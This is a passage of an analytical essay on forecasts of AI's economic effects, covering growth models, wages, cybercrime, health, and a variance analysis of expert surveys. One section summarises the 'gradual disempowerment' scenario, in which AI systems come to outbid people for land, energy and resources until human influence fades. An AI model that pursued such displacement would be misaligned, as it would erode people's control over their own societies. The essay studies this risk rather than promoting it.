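Each side is right about a different kind of use. A doctor who checks a treatment plan with a chatbot may catch a mistake, but the hospital still treats the same number of patients. Larger savings would require the hospital to let AI make some decisions alone, which also depends on regulators and insurers. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), summarising LEAP's first surveys, reports that experts expected generative AI to assist 18% of work hours in 2030, up from about 4% in November 2024. That would be fast by historical standards but would still leave most work hours unassisted. However, a hospital that waits until 2045 to let AI make decisions alone would not slow an AI company that automates its own research in 2027, so the evidence for slow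 diffusion is much more relevant to the economy than to the intelligence explosion.

### What a superhuman AI would still have to build

Some forecasters expect AI to overcome such delays by inventing new technology. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which the two camps wrote together, the forecasters behind *AI 2027* say the coming decade could bring nanofactories and Dyson swarms, vast fleets of solar collectors around the sun.

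In Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), Denain and Ho find it plausible that AI would quickly surpass human experts once it automated AI research. They question the further claim that enough brilliant workers could then produce almost any technology within a year or two. A nuclear weapon is much harder to make than an axe, and hardly anyone has worked out how hard nanotechnology would be. Denain and Ho propose choosing one technology and defining it exactly, specifying how many AI workers there are, how fast they think and what machines they control, and then estimating how long those workers would take to produce it.

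In what may be the only public attempt to estimate how fast robot-built industry could grow, Damon Binder designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with plenty of robot labour. He found that the system could double in size within weeks. A thousandfold expansion takes about ten doublings, which is 40 weeks at four weeks each and 20 years at two years each. Someone who expects AI to transform the physical world in a year therefore has to believe that robots could mine, refine, manufacture and install at the faster rate.

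One objection is that nobody can do engineering for a distant future. Denain and Ho answer that Konstantin Tsiolkovsky showed in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach space, 41 years before one did, though they admit they chose favourable examples. Tsiolkovsky's case also shows the limits of the method, since he was right about the physics but nobody could have used his calculation to predict the date. Another objection is that people cannot predict what a superintelligence would do. But if a billion AI systems, each only as good as the best human experts, could build a technology in a few years, then a billion cleverer ones could too. The argument doesn't work in reverse, because a superintelligence might succeed where the billion expert-level systems would fail.

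### Multiplying tasks by savings

Economists usually measure the effect of AI by its effect on total output, or GDP. The simplest calculation comes from Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*. If a task accounts for 1% of an economy's costs and becomes 10% cheaper, the economy can make the same things with 0.1% fewer resources. In general,

productivity gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks.

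Acemoglu estimates that AI will affect about 4.6% of tasks within ten years and cut their cost by about 14.4%. Multiplying the two figures gives a gain of roughly 0.7% over the decade. If AI instead affected half of all tasks and cut their cost by 60%, the gain would be 30%, or about 2.7% a year on top of ordinary growth. People who disagree about the total can use this formula to see whether they differ on how many tasks AI will affect or on how much it will save on each.

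The formula leaves out some effects. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that Acemoglu's paper hardly considers research, where better tools could raise the growth rate itself instead of providing a one-time gain. The formula also works best for small changes. If AI makes a large part of the economy's work almost free, the result depends on how well one kind of work can substitute for another.

### Weak links

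Slow tasks can hold back a whole economy, much as experiments hold back AI research. If an architect spends half her week drawing and half visiting building sites, and AI produces the drawings instantly, she can finish twice as many buildings. When one task cannot substitute for another, making half the work instant at most doubles output.

In most jobs they can replace one another a little. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is zero when extra work on one task cannot make up at all for too little of another, and higher the more easily it can. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, ask what would happen if AI did some tasks infinitely well and nothing else changed. If those tasks now account for a share s of GDP, output is multiplied by

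(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ)).

The table applies this formula to four cases.

| Tasks that AI does infinitely well | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of GDP) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| All cognitive work (a third of GDP) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Half of all tasks | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 95% of all tasks | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Jones and Tonetti set σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, at 0.3. At that value, even perfect automation of all cognitive work would raise output by less than a fifth. At 0.75, it would more than triple output. At 1 or above, doing a single task infinitely well would make output infinite, so they think σ must be below 1.

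Their calculation for cognitive work assumes that the people whose jobs AI takes over do nothing else useful. If they all moved into the remaining human jobs and did them as well as the people already there, the same formula would give a gain of about 48% instead of less than 20%. A lawyer may not make a good electrician, so the actual gain is probably between those two figures.

The paper then simulates future growth. If machines keep improving at their historical pace across private business, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and in 2060 people are just 13% richer than if growth had stayed constant. If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and output becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. No real economy can have infinite output, so the model no longer applies at that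 point, but the earlier years show how much growth depends on removing the last few weak links, even in the faster scenario.

These results rest on what Jones and Tonetti call a "heroic measurement". They asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate how far firms had automated each one over the past century. From those answers, they calculate that machines in private business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each performs. If the true pace of automation was half what ChatGPT estimated, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

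Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the gap between the two groups' forecasts to weak links. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, accepts weak links but expects automation to come sooner than the simulations allow, and mainly for that reason predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040.

Weak links also cast doubt on the idea that slow diffusion limits AI's harms as much as its benefits. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that weak links slow the benefits but may speed up the risks, because damage to a single link can do great harm. The arithmetic supports him. With σ at one half, infinitely good software makes the economy 2% richer, but an attack that cut software output to a tenth would make it 15% poorer, and one that cut it to a hundredth would destroy two thirds of the economy's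 output. Someone who uses AI to hack the financial system doesn't have to wait for banks to reorganise their work around AI. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that defenders will have AI too, but the defenders work in the cautious institutions that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to adopt it slowly.

### When machines make more machines

Growth could become explosive if AI removed the need for human labour altogether. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) considers production and research separately.

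Today an economy can build more machines but not more workers to run them. If machines could do all the work of production, including building more machines, their number would grow as fast as they could copy themselves. If technology improved as well, growth would keep accelerating, so the number of machines might double in one year and triple in the next. Scarce land would slow this down, but growth could still be fast. In Trammell and Korinek's model, if machines did all the work and land received 5% of income, the long-run growth rate would be 20 times the rate of technological progress. It is about 1.5 times that rate when machines and buildings receive a third of income.

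Automating research alone has a less certain effect because, as in AI research itself, ideas get harder to find. In a standard model,

growth rate of technology ∝ A^(−β) × R^λ,

where A is the level of technology, R is research effort, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how much extra researchers add. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate that λ/β is about one third for the economy as a whole. To keep technology growing at the same rate, research effort must then increase eightfold each time technology doubles. But if the number of production workers stays the same, a doubling of technology only doubles output, and so only doubles what society can spend on automated researchers. Progress therefore slows down.

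If λ is greater than β, research speeds up without limit. The ratio of λ to β appears to be about five for computer chips and above one for software, so this acceleration could begin in computing and spread. AI systems that do research might also raise the ratio in other fields, since a company can run many copies of its best system. But they may need data that only economic activity generates, in which case their progress would depend on economic growth.

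Even a temporary surge could matter, because a few years of work by millions of AI researchers could produce the robots that automate production, and growth would then no longer depend on the supply of workers. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as a human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly as many as there are human researchers in the world. The total computing capacity of Nvidia chips in use has been doubling about every ten months.

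*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) defines explosive growth as more than 30% a year, at which output doubles in under three years. One of its arguments doesn't depend on technology improving. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the computing to replace an average American worker might cost about $15,000. If AI could do everything such a worker does at that cost, an economy that saved a fifth of its income, as many Western countries have, could add AI workers and equipment fast enough to grow by 30% a year. They also consider regulation, shortages of energy and land, and people's preference for human service, and find that none of these rules out explosive growth. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. Erdil's 20% is for an intelligence explosion before 2029, a much earlier event, so the two estimates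 don't conflict.

LEAP's experts expect much slower growth. In the tenth wave, in June and July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked them to assume its rapid scenario, in which AI is at least as good as the best humans by the end of 2030. The median expert still expected advanced economies to grow by 5% in 2050, compared with about 2% a year over the past two decades, and gave a one-in-ten chance of growth of 10% or more. The models of full automation would predict much faster growth twenty years after such systems exist, so most of the experts must expect bottlenecks, regulation or slow adoption to slow it.

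Developing economies grew by 4.4% in 2025, and the median expert expects their growth in 2050 to be close to 6% even with rapid AI progress. Some forecasters argued that AI-driven robots would let rich countries bring manufacturing home, closing the traditional route out of poverty, in which workers move from farms to more productive factory jobs. If so, poor countries would grow faster than now but catch up more slowly. An economy with a fifth of a richer one's output takes about 70 years to catch up if it grows at 4.4% a year and the richer one grows at 2%, but about 170 years if they grow at 6% and 5%.

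### Wages, prices and the ownership of machines

Higher output does not guarantee higher pay. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year, of which workers receive 60 and the owners of capital receive 40. If automation raises output to 1,000 units but cuts the workers' share from 60% to 6%, workers still receive 60, while the owners receive 940. Trammell and Korinek find that full automation would almost certainly push the workers' share towards zero, but that wages could rise or fall.

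Wages would probably rise at first. While AI does only some tasks, people concentrate on the rest, and cheap machine work makes each hour of their labor more valuable, so the architect can charge for twice as many buildings. But once a machine can also do the last task, nobody will pay a person much more than the machine costs. Trammell and Korinek describe a model in which wages climb and then fall to a low level, though they note that the size of the fall depends on details nobody can yet measure. Some demand for people may last in areas such as childcare, sport and religious services, where customers care who does the work.

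Prices also matter. If a household earns $4,000 a month, pays $1,500 in rent and spends the rest on things that AI makes 80% cheaper, it could then live as before on $2,000 a month. But if data centres and newly rich investors compete for land and push its rent above $3,500, it would be worse off than before.

Economic models can show how much income would go to the owners of machines, but not who those owners will be. The same automation could ruin one worker and benefit another whose pension fund owns shares in AI companies, or whose government taxes those companies and pays everyone an income. Ana and Ben's forecasts of household poverty differed only on who would share in the income from automation.

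### Governments and crime

AI could also change how governments treat people. In LEAP's ninth wave, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how many of the world's ten largest economies would be authoritarian in 2040 according to the Economist Intelligence Unit's index. Two are today: China and Russia. Without assuming any particular pace of AI progress, the median expert expected the number to stay about the same. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the other eight would join them, and a 5% chance that at least three would.

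Forecasters who expected more authoritarian states argued that AI makes surveillance, censorship and repression more effective. Even if it does, whether governments would use it this way depends on courts, elections and armies. A government that already wants to silence its critics gains more from better surveillance than one that would lose office for using it. As with the forecasts of catastrophe, the 25% does not measure the effect of rapid progress alone.

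On 12 June 2026, shortly after the survey closed, the United States suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. LEAP had asked about restrictions on a first release, and the order did not count as one because the models were already out. The order still shows that officials can intervene in the spread of AI within days, although a rule about foreigners' access is much simpler to write than one about how hospitals or employers may use AI.

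For cybercrime, the forecasts concern losses reported to the FBI, which were nearly $21 billion in 2025.

| AI progress to the end of 2030 | Losses in 2026 | Losses in 2028 | Losses in 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | $25 billion | $35 billion | $46 billion |
| Rapid | $31 billion | $50 billion | $70 billion |

These are the median expert's answers. Reported losses have doubled since 2022, growing about 27% a year. Even the rapid forecast implies growth of only 22% a year from 2025 to 2031, so the experts expect AI to prolong this trend, and most do not expect it to make losses grow faster. But they gave a one-in-four chance that, if progress is rapid, losses will reach at least $93 billion in 2031, which would be growth of 28% a year.

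Forecasters disagree about whether AI helps attackers more than defenders. Those who gave high estimates thought it did, because companies replace old systems slowly and people remain easy to fool with a faked voice or a personalized message. Someone who expects banks and software companies to use the same AI to find weaknesses before attackers do should give a lower estimate.

### Health

Much can happen between a discovery and its effect on people's lives, as the health forecasts show. About 2.5 million people died of tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2023. The median expert in LEAP's tenth wave expected 1.65 million deaths from these diseases in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid.

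Many forecasters doubted that treatments discovered by AI would be the main reason for a fall in the near term. Existing drugs can cure tuberculosis and malaria and control HIV, but people still die because they are poor or live far from a working clinic. A new drug would not reach them any more easily. Several forecasters thought AI could save lives by reducing poverty, but that depends on growth in developing economies, which the same panel expected rapid progress to help least. A person could therefore accept every claim about AI's power to discover drugs and still expect a number close to 1.65 million.

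Life expectancy in the United States is now 79 years. The median expert expected it to reach 85 by 2100 with slow AI progress and 95 with rapid progress. It rose by about 13 years in the 77 years from 1946 to 2023. Over the 77 years from 2023 to 2100, the gain would be 6 years with slow progress, less than half the past gain, and 16 years with rapid progress, only a little more than the past gain. The rapid forecast is modest for a world in which AI surpassed the best scientists seventy years earlier, perhaps because many of the past gains came from preventing early deaths, and further gains require people who are already old to live longer.

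Forecasters disagreed about who would benefit. Many expected richer Americans to gain most, while optimists thought AI would reduce the main causes of death in ways nearly everyone could afford. Some pointed out that people in Monaco and San Marino already live longer than Americans, so the United States could raise its life expectancy a good deal without new science.

### Satisfaction, relationships and judgment

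Forecasters expected these changes to make people barely more satisfied with their lives. In the Gallup World Poll, people rate their lives from 0 to 10, and the world average was 5.44 in 2025. Most median forecasts for 2040 are only about 5.5 or 5.6, whether AI progress is slow or rapid, and no group's median exceeds 6.1.

The forecasters gave three main reasons. The average has barely moved in more than a decade, even through a pandemic and a burst of inflation. The owners of AI may keep most of the new wealth. And people who lose their work may also lose their sense of purpose. Governments could tax and redistribute the wealth, but that would not give people who had lost their work something worthwhile to do. The first reason may reflect the measure more than the effects of AI. An average that hardly moved when the pandemic killed millions might also hardly move if life improved greatly,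 especially if people judge their lives by comparison with their neighbours'. The forecasts also stop in 2040, before most of the health gains the same panel expected.

By another measure, people seem to value AI a great deal. The median expert predicted that American chatbot users would want an average of about $450 to give up AI for a month in 2026, and $1,500 in 2030 if progress is rapid. A minority of heavy users pushes up the average, so a typical user would accept much less.

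In LEAP's eighth wave, the Forecasting Research Institute asked whether AI would make Americans better or worse at several things over the next 20 years.

| Expected effect of AI | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better at solving problems | 72.7% | 69.8% | 48.6% |
| Worse at forming meaningful relationships | 68.4% | 50.9% | 66.7% |

Among experts, 58.3% expected people to get better at making difficult decisions. Among the public, 36.9% expected this and 39% expected people to get worse. Part of the gap may come from different readings of the question. A student who solves equations with AI is better at solving problems while the AI is available, but may be worse without it. Experts may have been thinking of people's ability with AI, and the public of their ability without it.

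Experts and the public agree about AI's effect on relationships, while superforecasters are less sure. According to Wladawsky-Berger, LEAP's experts expected 15% of adults to use AI for companionship by 2030 and 30% by 2040, up from 6%. Whether that weakens relationships depends on what the AI replaces. It may replace an evening of television for a lonely widower, or the awkward conversations through which a teenager learns to make friends. Surveys of how many people use AI companions cannot distinguish these cases, but studies that follow the same people for several years could.

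### Losing influence without a takeover

Even if all these forecasts turn out well, people could slowly lose control of their societies. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this could happen even if no AI system seized power or deceived anyone. They think economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well today partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions cannot function without human work. In the United States, workers receive about 60% of GDP and consumers account for about 70% of spending. A government that depends on taxes from wages has a reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated and reasonably content.

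If AI does the work better and more cheaply, that reason weakens. A company that insists on human managers loses business to one that doesn't. Parents and employers invest less in skills that machines will soon have, which makes people even less competitive. The state comes to rely on taxes from AI companies, which can use their money to influence politicians and public opinion. Voters might try to protect wages by law, but they would be relying on a state that needed them less and a public debate that AI increasingly shaped.

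Kulveit and colleagues describe two degrees of disempowerment. In the milder one, people remain rich but have less and less say in what the economy does. In the more extreme one, AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials until many people cannot afford basic necessities. The researchers consider even the milder version an enormous loss and say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent disempowerment. Making each AI system do what its owner wants would not be enough, since every owner could have good reasons to replace people with AI.

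Kulveit and colleagues also challenge Narayanan and Kapoor, but unlike the AI Futures Project's argument, theirs doesn't depend on fast progress. Narayanan and Kapoor see a slow transition as a series of opportunities to steer it. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to miss most of those opportunities, because each step in the transition brings profit or convenience to whoever takes it.

Norway is a partial counterexample to the claim about taxes. Its government gets a large part of its income from oil and gas, which need few workers, and it remains democratic. But Norwegians had strong institutions before they found oil, and most of them still have jobs, so their example shows only that a government can resist the incentive. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of two such scenarios, points out that both assume AI progress continues without interruption while people gradually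 lose power. If progress stalled, or if some essential work always needed people, the weak links that hold back growth would also protect human influence, because the people doing that work could refuse to do it. The most extreme forms of gradual disempowerment and of explosive growth therefore depend on much the same condition, that AI can replace people at nearly everything.

Voters might not notice the milder form until it was hard to reverse. Kulveit and colleagues expect it to look like prosperity, with fast growth and new technology. A country could match LEAP's rapid forecasts for income and life expectancy while its citizens' votes and work counted for less every year.

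## Measuring which step the disagreement comes from

Two economists may forecast very different growth because they expect AI to have different capabilities, or because they expect different effects from the same capabilities. Better measurements of what AI can do would help with the first kind of disagreement. The second calls for evidence about how quickly firms adopt new technology and how well machines can replace people.

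### The case that forecasters imagine different AI

Tom Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) compares 14 forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth, and their assumptions. At the low end, Acemoglu expects AI to affect few tasks within ten years and to add only 0.07 percentage points to annual growth. At the high end, a model by Korinek and Suh assumes AI can do every task within 20 years. Growth then reaches about 18% a year while wages fall by about 85%. In Epoch AI's GATE model, enormous investment in computing automates most tasks within two decades, and growth reaches 30% a year by 2035.

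Cunningham concluded in October 2025 that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". On this view, forecasters differ mainly over how fast AI will improve, and much less over how fast firms will adopt it or how well it can substitute for human labor.

One pair of forecasts in the table fits this conclusion badly. Aghion and Bunel put their own estimates into Acemoglu's formula and got a median of 0.68 points a year, nearly ten times his result. Both calculations are about AI much like that of 2024, so the gap probably comes mainly from different estimates of how much firms will gain from it. But a difference of 0.6 points is tiny beside growth of 18% or 30%, so how much such disputes matter depends on whether we compare ratios or percentage points.

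A model's result may also differ from what its author expects. Ege Erdil, the GATE paper's lead author, said that he did not personally predict 30% annual growth in the United States over the next ten years. Shenk (2026), in *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*, traces a similar range of forecasts to three assumptions that people can already test. The Carnegie Endowment's *The AI Labor Debate* reduces the argument about jobs to two core disputes, but one of them combines the pace of AI progress with the barriers to adoption. To separate pace from barriers, researchers have to ask the same people about both.

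### A survey that asked about both

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues did this between October 2025 and February 2026 for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026). Their final sample contained 69 economists, 27 people from the AI industry, 25 who work on AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. Participants took eight hours on average to complete the survey. They estimated how likely each of three scenarios was, and forecast the American economy unconditionally and on the assumption that each scenario occurred.

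The scenarios were LEAP's slow, moderate and rapid ones. In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost any freelance programming job that takes an expert up to five days, and robots can load a dishwasher as fast as most people. In the rapid scenario, AI researchers finish years of work in months or even days, a single system can write a prize-winning novel and negotiate the contract, and robots can fix the plumbing in any home. An ability counts only if AI is about as reliable as a professional and costs no more.

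Karger and colleagues asked for the probability that a panel of experts in 2030 would choose each scenario more often than the others. This avoided the confusion in LEAP's first report between the probability of a scenario and its share of the votes. The average economist gave slow progress 39%, moderate progress 47% and rapid progress 14%.

The table gives the median economist's forecasts. Growth is the average annual rate over five years. Participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, and it was 62.6% in January 2025.

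| AI progress to the end of 2030 | Growth, 2025–2029 | Growth, 2045–2049 | Participation, 2030 | Participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 2.0% | 2.0% | 61.5% | 59.2% |
| Moderate | 2.6% | 2.8% | 60.7% | 57.0% |
| Rapid | 3.3% | 3.5% | 59.3% | 55.0% |
| No scenario assumed | 2.5% | 2.5% | 61.0% | 58.3% |

Even with rapid progress, the median economist expects slower growth than the United States had from 1951 to 1973, when it averaged about 4% a year. By 2050, the extra growth would still make the economy 25% larger than in the unconditional forecast. Labor force participation of 55% would be the lowest since well before most women had paid jobs. The 4.2-point gap in participation between slow and rapid progress amounts to about 11 million people at today's population, though the scenarios may differ in more than AI progress.

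The AI experts (the industry and policy groups combined) expected more growth. Assuming rapid progress, their median growth forecast for 2045–2049 was 5.3%, compared with 4.0% for superforecasters and 4.5% for the public. Their median forecast for participation in 2050 was 54%, close to the economists'. No group's median growth forecast was near 30%.

Individual economists were much less certain than the median forecasts suggest. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the study, reports that with rapid progress their typical 80% range was 1% to 7% for growth in 2045–2049 and 45.5% to 61% for participation in 2050. Economists most often attributed their modest growth forecasts to slow and uneven adoption, but they also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars and shortages of electricity and chips. Respondents with unusually high forecasts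 tended to expect scientific breakthroughs large enough to outweigh such obstacles.

### Dividing up the variance

Variance measures how widely numbers spread around their average. To calculate it, we square each number's distance from the average, then average the squares. If we sort the numbers into groups, the total variance equals the average variance inside the groups plus the variance of the groups' averages. This is called the law of total variance.

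Suppose a forecaster thinks growth of 1%, 3%, 5% and 7% equally likely, with the two lower figures possible only if AI progress is slow and the two higher ones only if it is rapid. The average is 4% and the variance is 5. Within each scenario, both figures are one point from their average, so the variance is 1. The scenario averages, 2% and 6%, are each two points from 4%, so the variance between scenarios is 4. Uncertainty about the scenario therefore accounts for four fifths of the total variance.

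Karger and colleagues apply the law more than once, because their forecasts vary by person as well as by scenario. They combine slow and moderate progress into one scenario, so that progress is either rapid or not. If Y is the outcome, R the scenario and I the forecaster, then

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | R, I)] + E[Var(E[Y | R, I] | R)] + E[Var(E[Y | R] | I)] + Var(E[E[Y | R] | I]),

where E means an average and the bar means "given". The first term is each forecaster's uncertainty about the outcome once the scenario is known. The second is the disagreement between forecasters about what happens in a given scenario. The third is each forecaster's uncertainty about which scenario will occur, and the fourth is their disagreement about how likely the scenarios are. Cunningham's view implies that the fourth term should be larger than the second.

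The paper illustrates the formula with two invented forecasters. Forecaster A gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects growth of 8% if it happens and 2% otherwise. Forecaster B gives it a 10% chance and expects growth of 6% and 2.4%, respectively. For both, the growth forecast has a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 0.9 percentage points if rapid progress happens and 0.6 otherwise.

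If we give the two equal weight, rapid progress has a 25% chance. A contributes four fifths of that chance, so average growth with rapid progress is 0.8 × 8% + 0.2 × 6% = 7.6%. A contributes two fifths of the chance of slower progress, so average growth in that case is 0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 2.4% = 2.24%. The variance between scenarios is then

0.25 × 0.75 × (7.6 − 2.24)² = 5.39.

Within the scenarios, the forecasters' own uncertainty adds 0.25 × 0.9² + 0.75 × 0.6² = 0.47 to the variance. Their disagreement about growth adds 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.2 × (8 − 6)² if progress is rapid and 0.75 × 0.4 × 0.6 × (2.4 − 2)² if it isn't. Together these two terms come to 0.19. The total variance is 6.05, of which the difference between the scenarios accounts for 5.39, or 89%.

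Of that 89%, 78 percentage points come from A and B each being unsure which scenario will happen, and only 11 come from their disagreement about the scenarios' probabilities. Their disagreement about growth within the scenarios accounts for just 3% of the total, so A and B disagree mainly about the AI.

Two people can run a simpler check by swapping numbers. A's overall forecast is 4.4% and B's is 2.76%. If B adopted A's probabilities but kept his own growth forecasts, his overall forecast would rise to 3.84%, closing about two thirds of the gap. If he instead adopted A's growth forecasts but kept his own probabilities, it would fall to 2.6%, widening the gap.

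### What the experts disagreed about

The survey's forecasts look very different from the example. The table compares the example with the economists' and AI experts' combined forecasts of growth in 2045–2049.

| Source of variance | Example | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's uncertainty within a scenario | 8% | 69.1% |
| Disagreement within a scenario | 3% | 26.3% |
| Each person's uncertainty about the scenario | 78% | 4.2% |
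| Disagreement about the scenarios' probabilities | 11% | 0.3% |

The experts' disagreement about growth within scenarios has a standard deviation of a little over one percentage point, while their disagreement about the scenarios' probabilities moves growth forecasts by only about a tenth of a point. Karger and colleagues therefore reject Cunningham's conclusion and argue that experts disagree mainly about the economic effects of AI. Disagreement within scenarios was also larger than disagreement about probabilities for participation, household income, unemployment and wealth inequality, in every group and at both dates. For participation in 2050, it made up 51.5% of the experts' variance, more than individual experts' uncertainty within scenarios did.

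A comparison that needs no fitted distributions gives a similar result. Economists who gave rapid progress more than the median chance of 10% had a median unconditional growth forecast of 3.0% for 2045–2049, compared with 2.5% for the rest, and the two groups' forecasts overlapped heavily. Dividing economists by the growth they expect from rapid progress separates them much more sharply. Those who thought it would bring growth of at least 5% by 2030 had a median forecast of 46.6% for participation in 2050 under rapid progress, compared with 58% for the rest.

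The figure of 0.3% doesn't mean that experts agree about AI. The middle half of economists gave rapid progress anything from 7% to 20%. These differences hardly affect their growth forecasts because the scenarios' average growth rates are so close together. The fourth term of the formula equals

variance of the forecasters' probabilities × (difference in average growth between the scenarios)².

That difference was 5.4 points in the example but only about 1.3 among the experts. If the experts' difference were ten times as large and nothing else changed, the fourth term would be a hundred times as large, about the same size as the disagreement within scenarios.

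This partly reconciles the two results. Cunningham's table includes models in which very capable AI brings growth of 18% or 30%, so the result depends heavily on whether such AI arrives. Most of the surveyed experts think even rapid progress would raise growth only modestly, so their forecasts depend little on how likely they think rapid progress is. For them, the dispute over economic effects comes first. For people who already expect explosive growth from AI that can do everything, the main remaining question is whether and when such AI will arrive.

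### Progress after 2030

The scenarios specify what AI can do at the end of 2030 but not after that, while the growth forecasts extend to 2049. Suppose two economists agree exactly on how any given AI would affect the economy. Both assume rapid progress to 2030, but one expects AI to stop improving in 2031 and the other expects robots that can build more robots by 2040. The first might forecast 3% growth and the second 12%. The formula would count their whole disagreement as economic, although it is entirely about AI.

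The problem is probably worst in the slow and moderate progress scenarios, which leave AI the most room to improve after 2030. These two scenarios account for about three quarters of the experts' disagreement within scenarios about growth in 2045–2049. The LEAP expert panel's median date for AGI was 2050, provided the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists. Some forecasters may therefore have imagined an economy in the late 2040s that already had AGI, and others one that did not yet have it.

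Forecasts for 2025–2029 leave much less time for such differences to develop. In these forecasts, disagreement within scenarios accounted for 15.5% of the experts' variance and disagreement about probabilities for 0.4%. This supports Karger and colleagues, but even these forecasts don't fully separate disagreement about AI from disagreement about economics. The growth period ends at the start of 2030, a year before the date for which the scenarios specify AI's abilities, so someone who expects the decisive advances during 2030 would forecast little effect on growth before then.

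Combining slow and moderate progress also hides some disagreement about AI. The middle half of economists put the probability of slow progress between 17% and 60%. Suppose one economist chooses 17% and another 60%, but both give rapid progress 10% and accept the median growth forecasts of 2.0% for slow progress and 2.8% for moderate progress. Their average growth forecasts for the combined scenario are then about 2.6% and 2.3%. The formula counts this difference as disagreement about economics, even though it comes from their views about AI. The difference is too small to explain most of the overall disagreement.

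Two people may also read the same scenario differently. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this but think it had a limited effect, because participants who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, assuming faster progress in mental work and slower progress in robotics. It is harder to tell whether participants took the rapid scenario literally. In *Taking AGI Literally*, a later draft, Cunningham (2026) says that after two years of work on the economics of AI he had never really asked himself what would happen if computers could do everything people can. He now thinks that "things would go bananas". A forecaster who reads about robots that can fix any plumbing but pictures a better chatbot will give a low growth forecast, and the formula will mistakenly attribute that forecast to a view about economics.

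### The cap, the missing answers and the sample

Karger and colleagues capped growth forecasts at 10% a year in their analysis so that a few extreme forecasts would not dominate the variance. But a quarter of the AI experts forecast growth of 10% or more in 2045–2049 if progress is rapid. Suppose two people agree that growth will be 30% with rapid progress and 2.5% otherwise, but one gives rapid progress a 10% chance and the other a 30% chance. Their overall forecasts would differ by 5.5 percentage points without the cap, but by only 1.5 with it.

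The cap also hides disagreement about effects, because someone who expects 30% growth looks the same as someone who expects 10%. If only a minority expects explosive growth, removing the cap would probably add more disagreement about effects than about probabilities. The cap therefore makes the percentages a poor guide to how much the most extreme forecasters differ from everyone else, but it doesn't clearly favour the paper's conclusion.

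The missing answers would probably have made the scenarios look more important. Participants gave a full range of outcomes only for rapid progress and for their unconditional forecast, so the researchers had to work out the range for slower progress from those two. They dropped forecasts for which this was impossible, including 16% of the economists' and 13% of the AI experts' forecasts of growth in 2045–2049. For example, someone might give rapid progress a 30% chance, forecast median growth of 8% if it happens, and give growth above 6% only a 10% chance overall. These answers conflict, because the first two imply at least a 15% chance of growth above 8%. People who think the scenario makes a large difference are more likely to contradict themselves in this way, so their forecasts are more likely to be dropped.

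The sample was small and selective. The researchers contacted 4,866 experts and kept the answers of 121. Only two of the 69 economists came from the group of well-known economists, which included Nobel prize winners. Senior and North American economists were underrepresented, so the researchers gave their answers more weight. This lowered the economists' growth forecast for 2045–2049 under rapid progress from 4.0% to 3.5%, and their participation forecast for 2050 from 58% to 55%. The survey also included just 27 people from the AI industry, so it provides little evidence of how much those who build AI disagree with one another.

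Participants saw charts of past growth as they answered, which may have drawn their forecasts towards the historical average. When they gave their probabilities for the scenarios, they also saw the average answers of an earlier panel. Any influence from those averages would have reduced the disagreement that was measured at 0.3%.

The survey closed in February 2026, and much has changed since. LEAP's economists, who answered a shorter version that month, already gave rapid progress a median chance of 20%, twice the survey's figure. Their growth forecasts were similar to the survey's, as one would expect if most economists think growth depends little on the scenario. But the 2026 advances in mathematics and AI research may have divided experts more sharply over what AI will soon be able to do.

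A better survey would specify AI's abilities in 2035 and 2045 as well as 2030, with separate scenarios for mental and physical work. It would also specify how much of the economy's work AI does. For example, researchers could ask for growth forecasts assuming that AI can do nearly all office work in 2045 but does only a fifth of it, and again assuming that it does four fifths. That would separate disputes about adoption from disputes about how adoption affects output. People do seem to disagree about adoption. Assuming rapid progress, the median economist in Karger and colleagues' survey expected generative AI to assist 62% of work hours in 2050, while the median superforecaster expected 33%. The new survey should also collect a full range of outcomes for every scenario, without a cap, and recruit enough people who expect explosive growth to show where they disagree with the rest.

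### Similar forecasts, different preferences

Karger and colleagues also asked whether the United States should adopt each of six policies, and how each would affect growth and participation. One was a job guarantee, with the government offering any adult a job paying at least $15 an hour. Another was a universal basic income of $1,000 a month for every adult, funded by a 15% tax on goods and services.

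| | Economists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Support a job guarantee | 13.7% | 57.1% |
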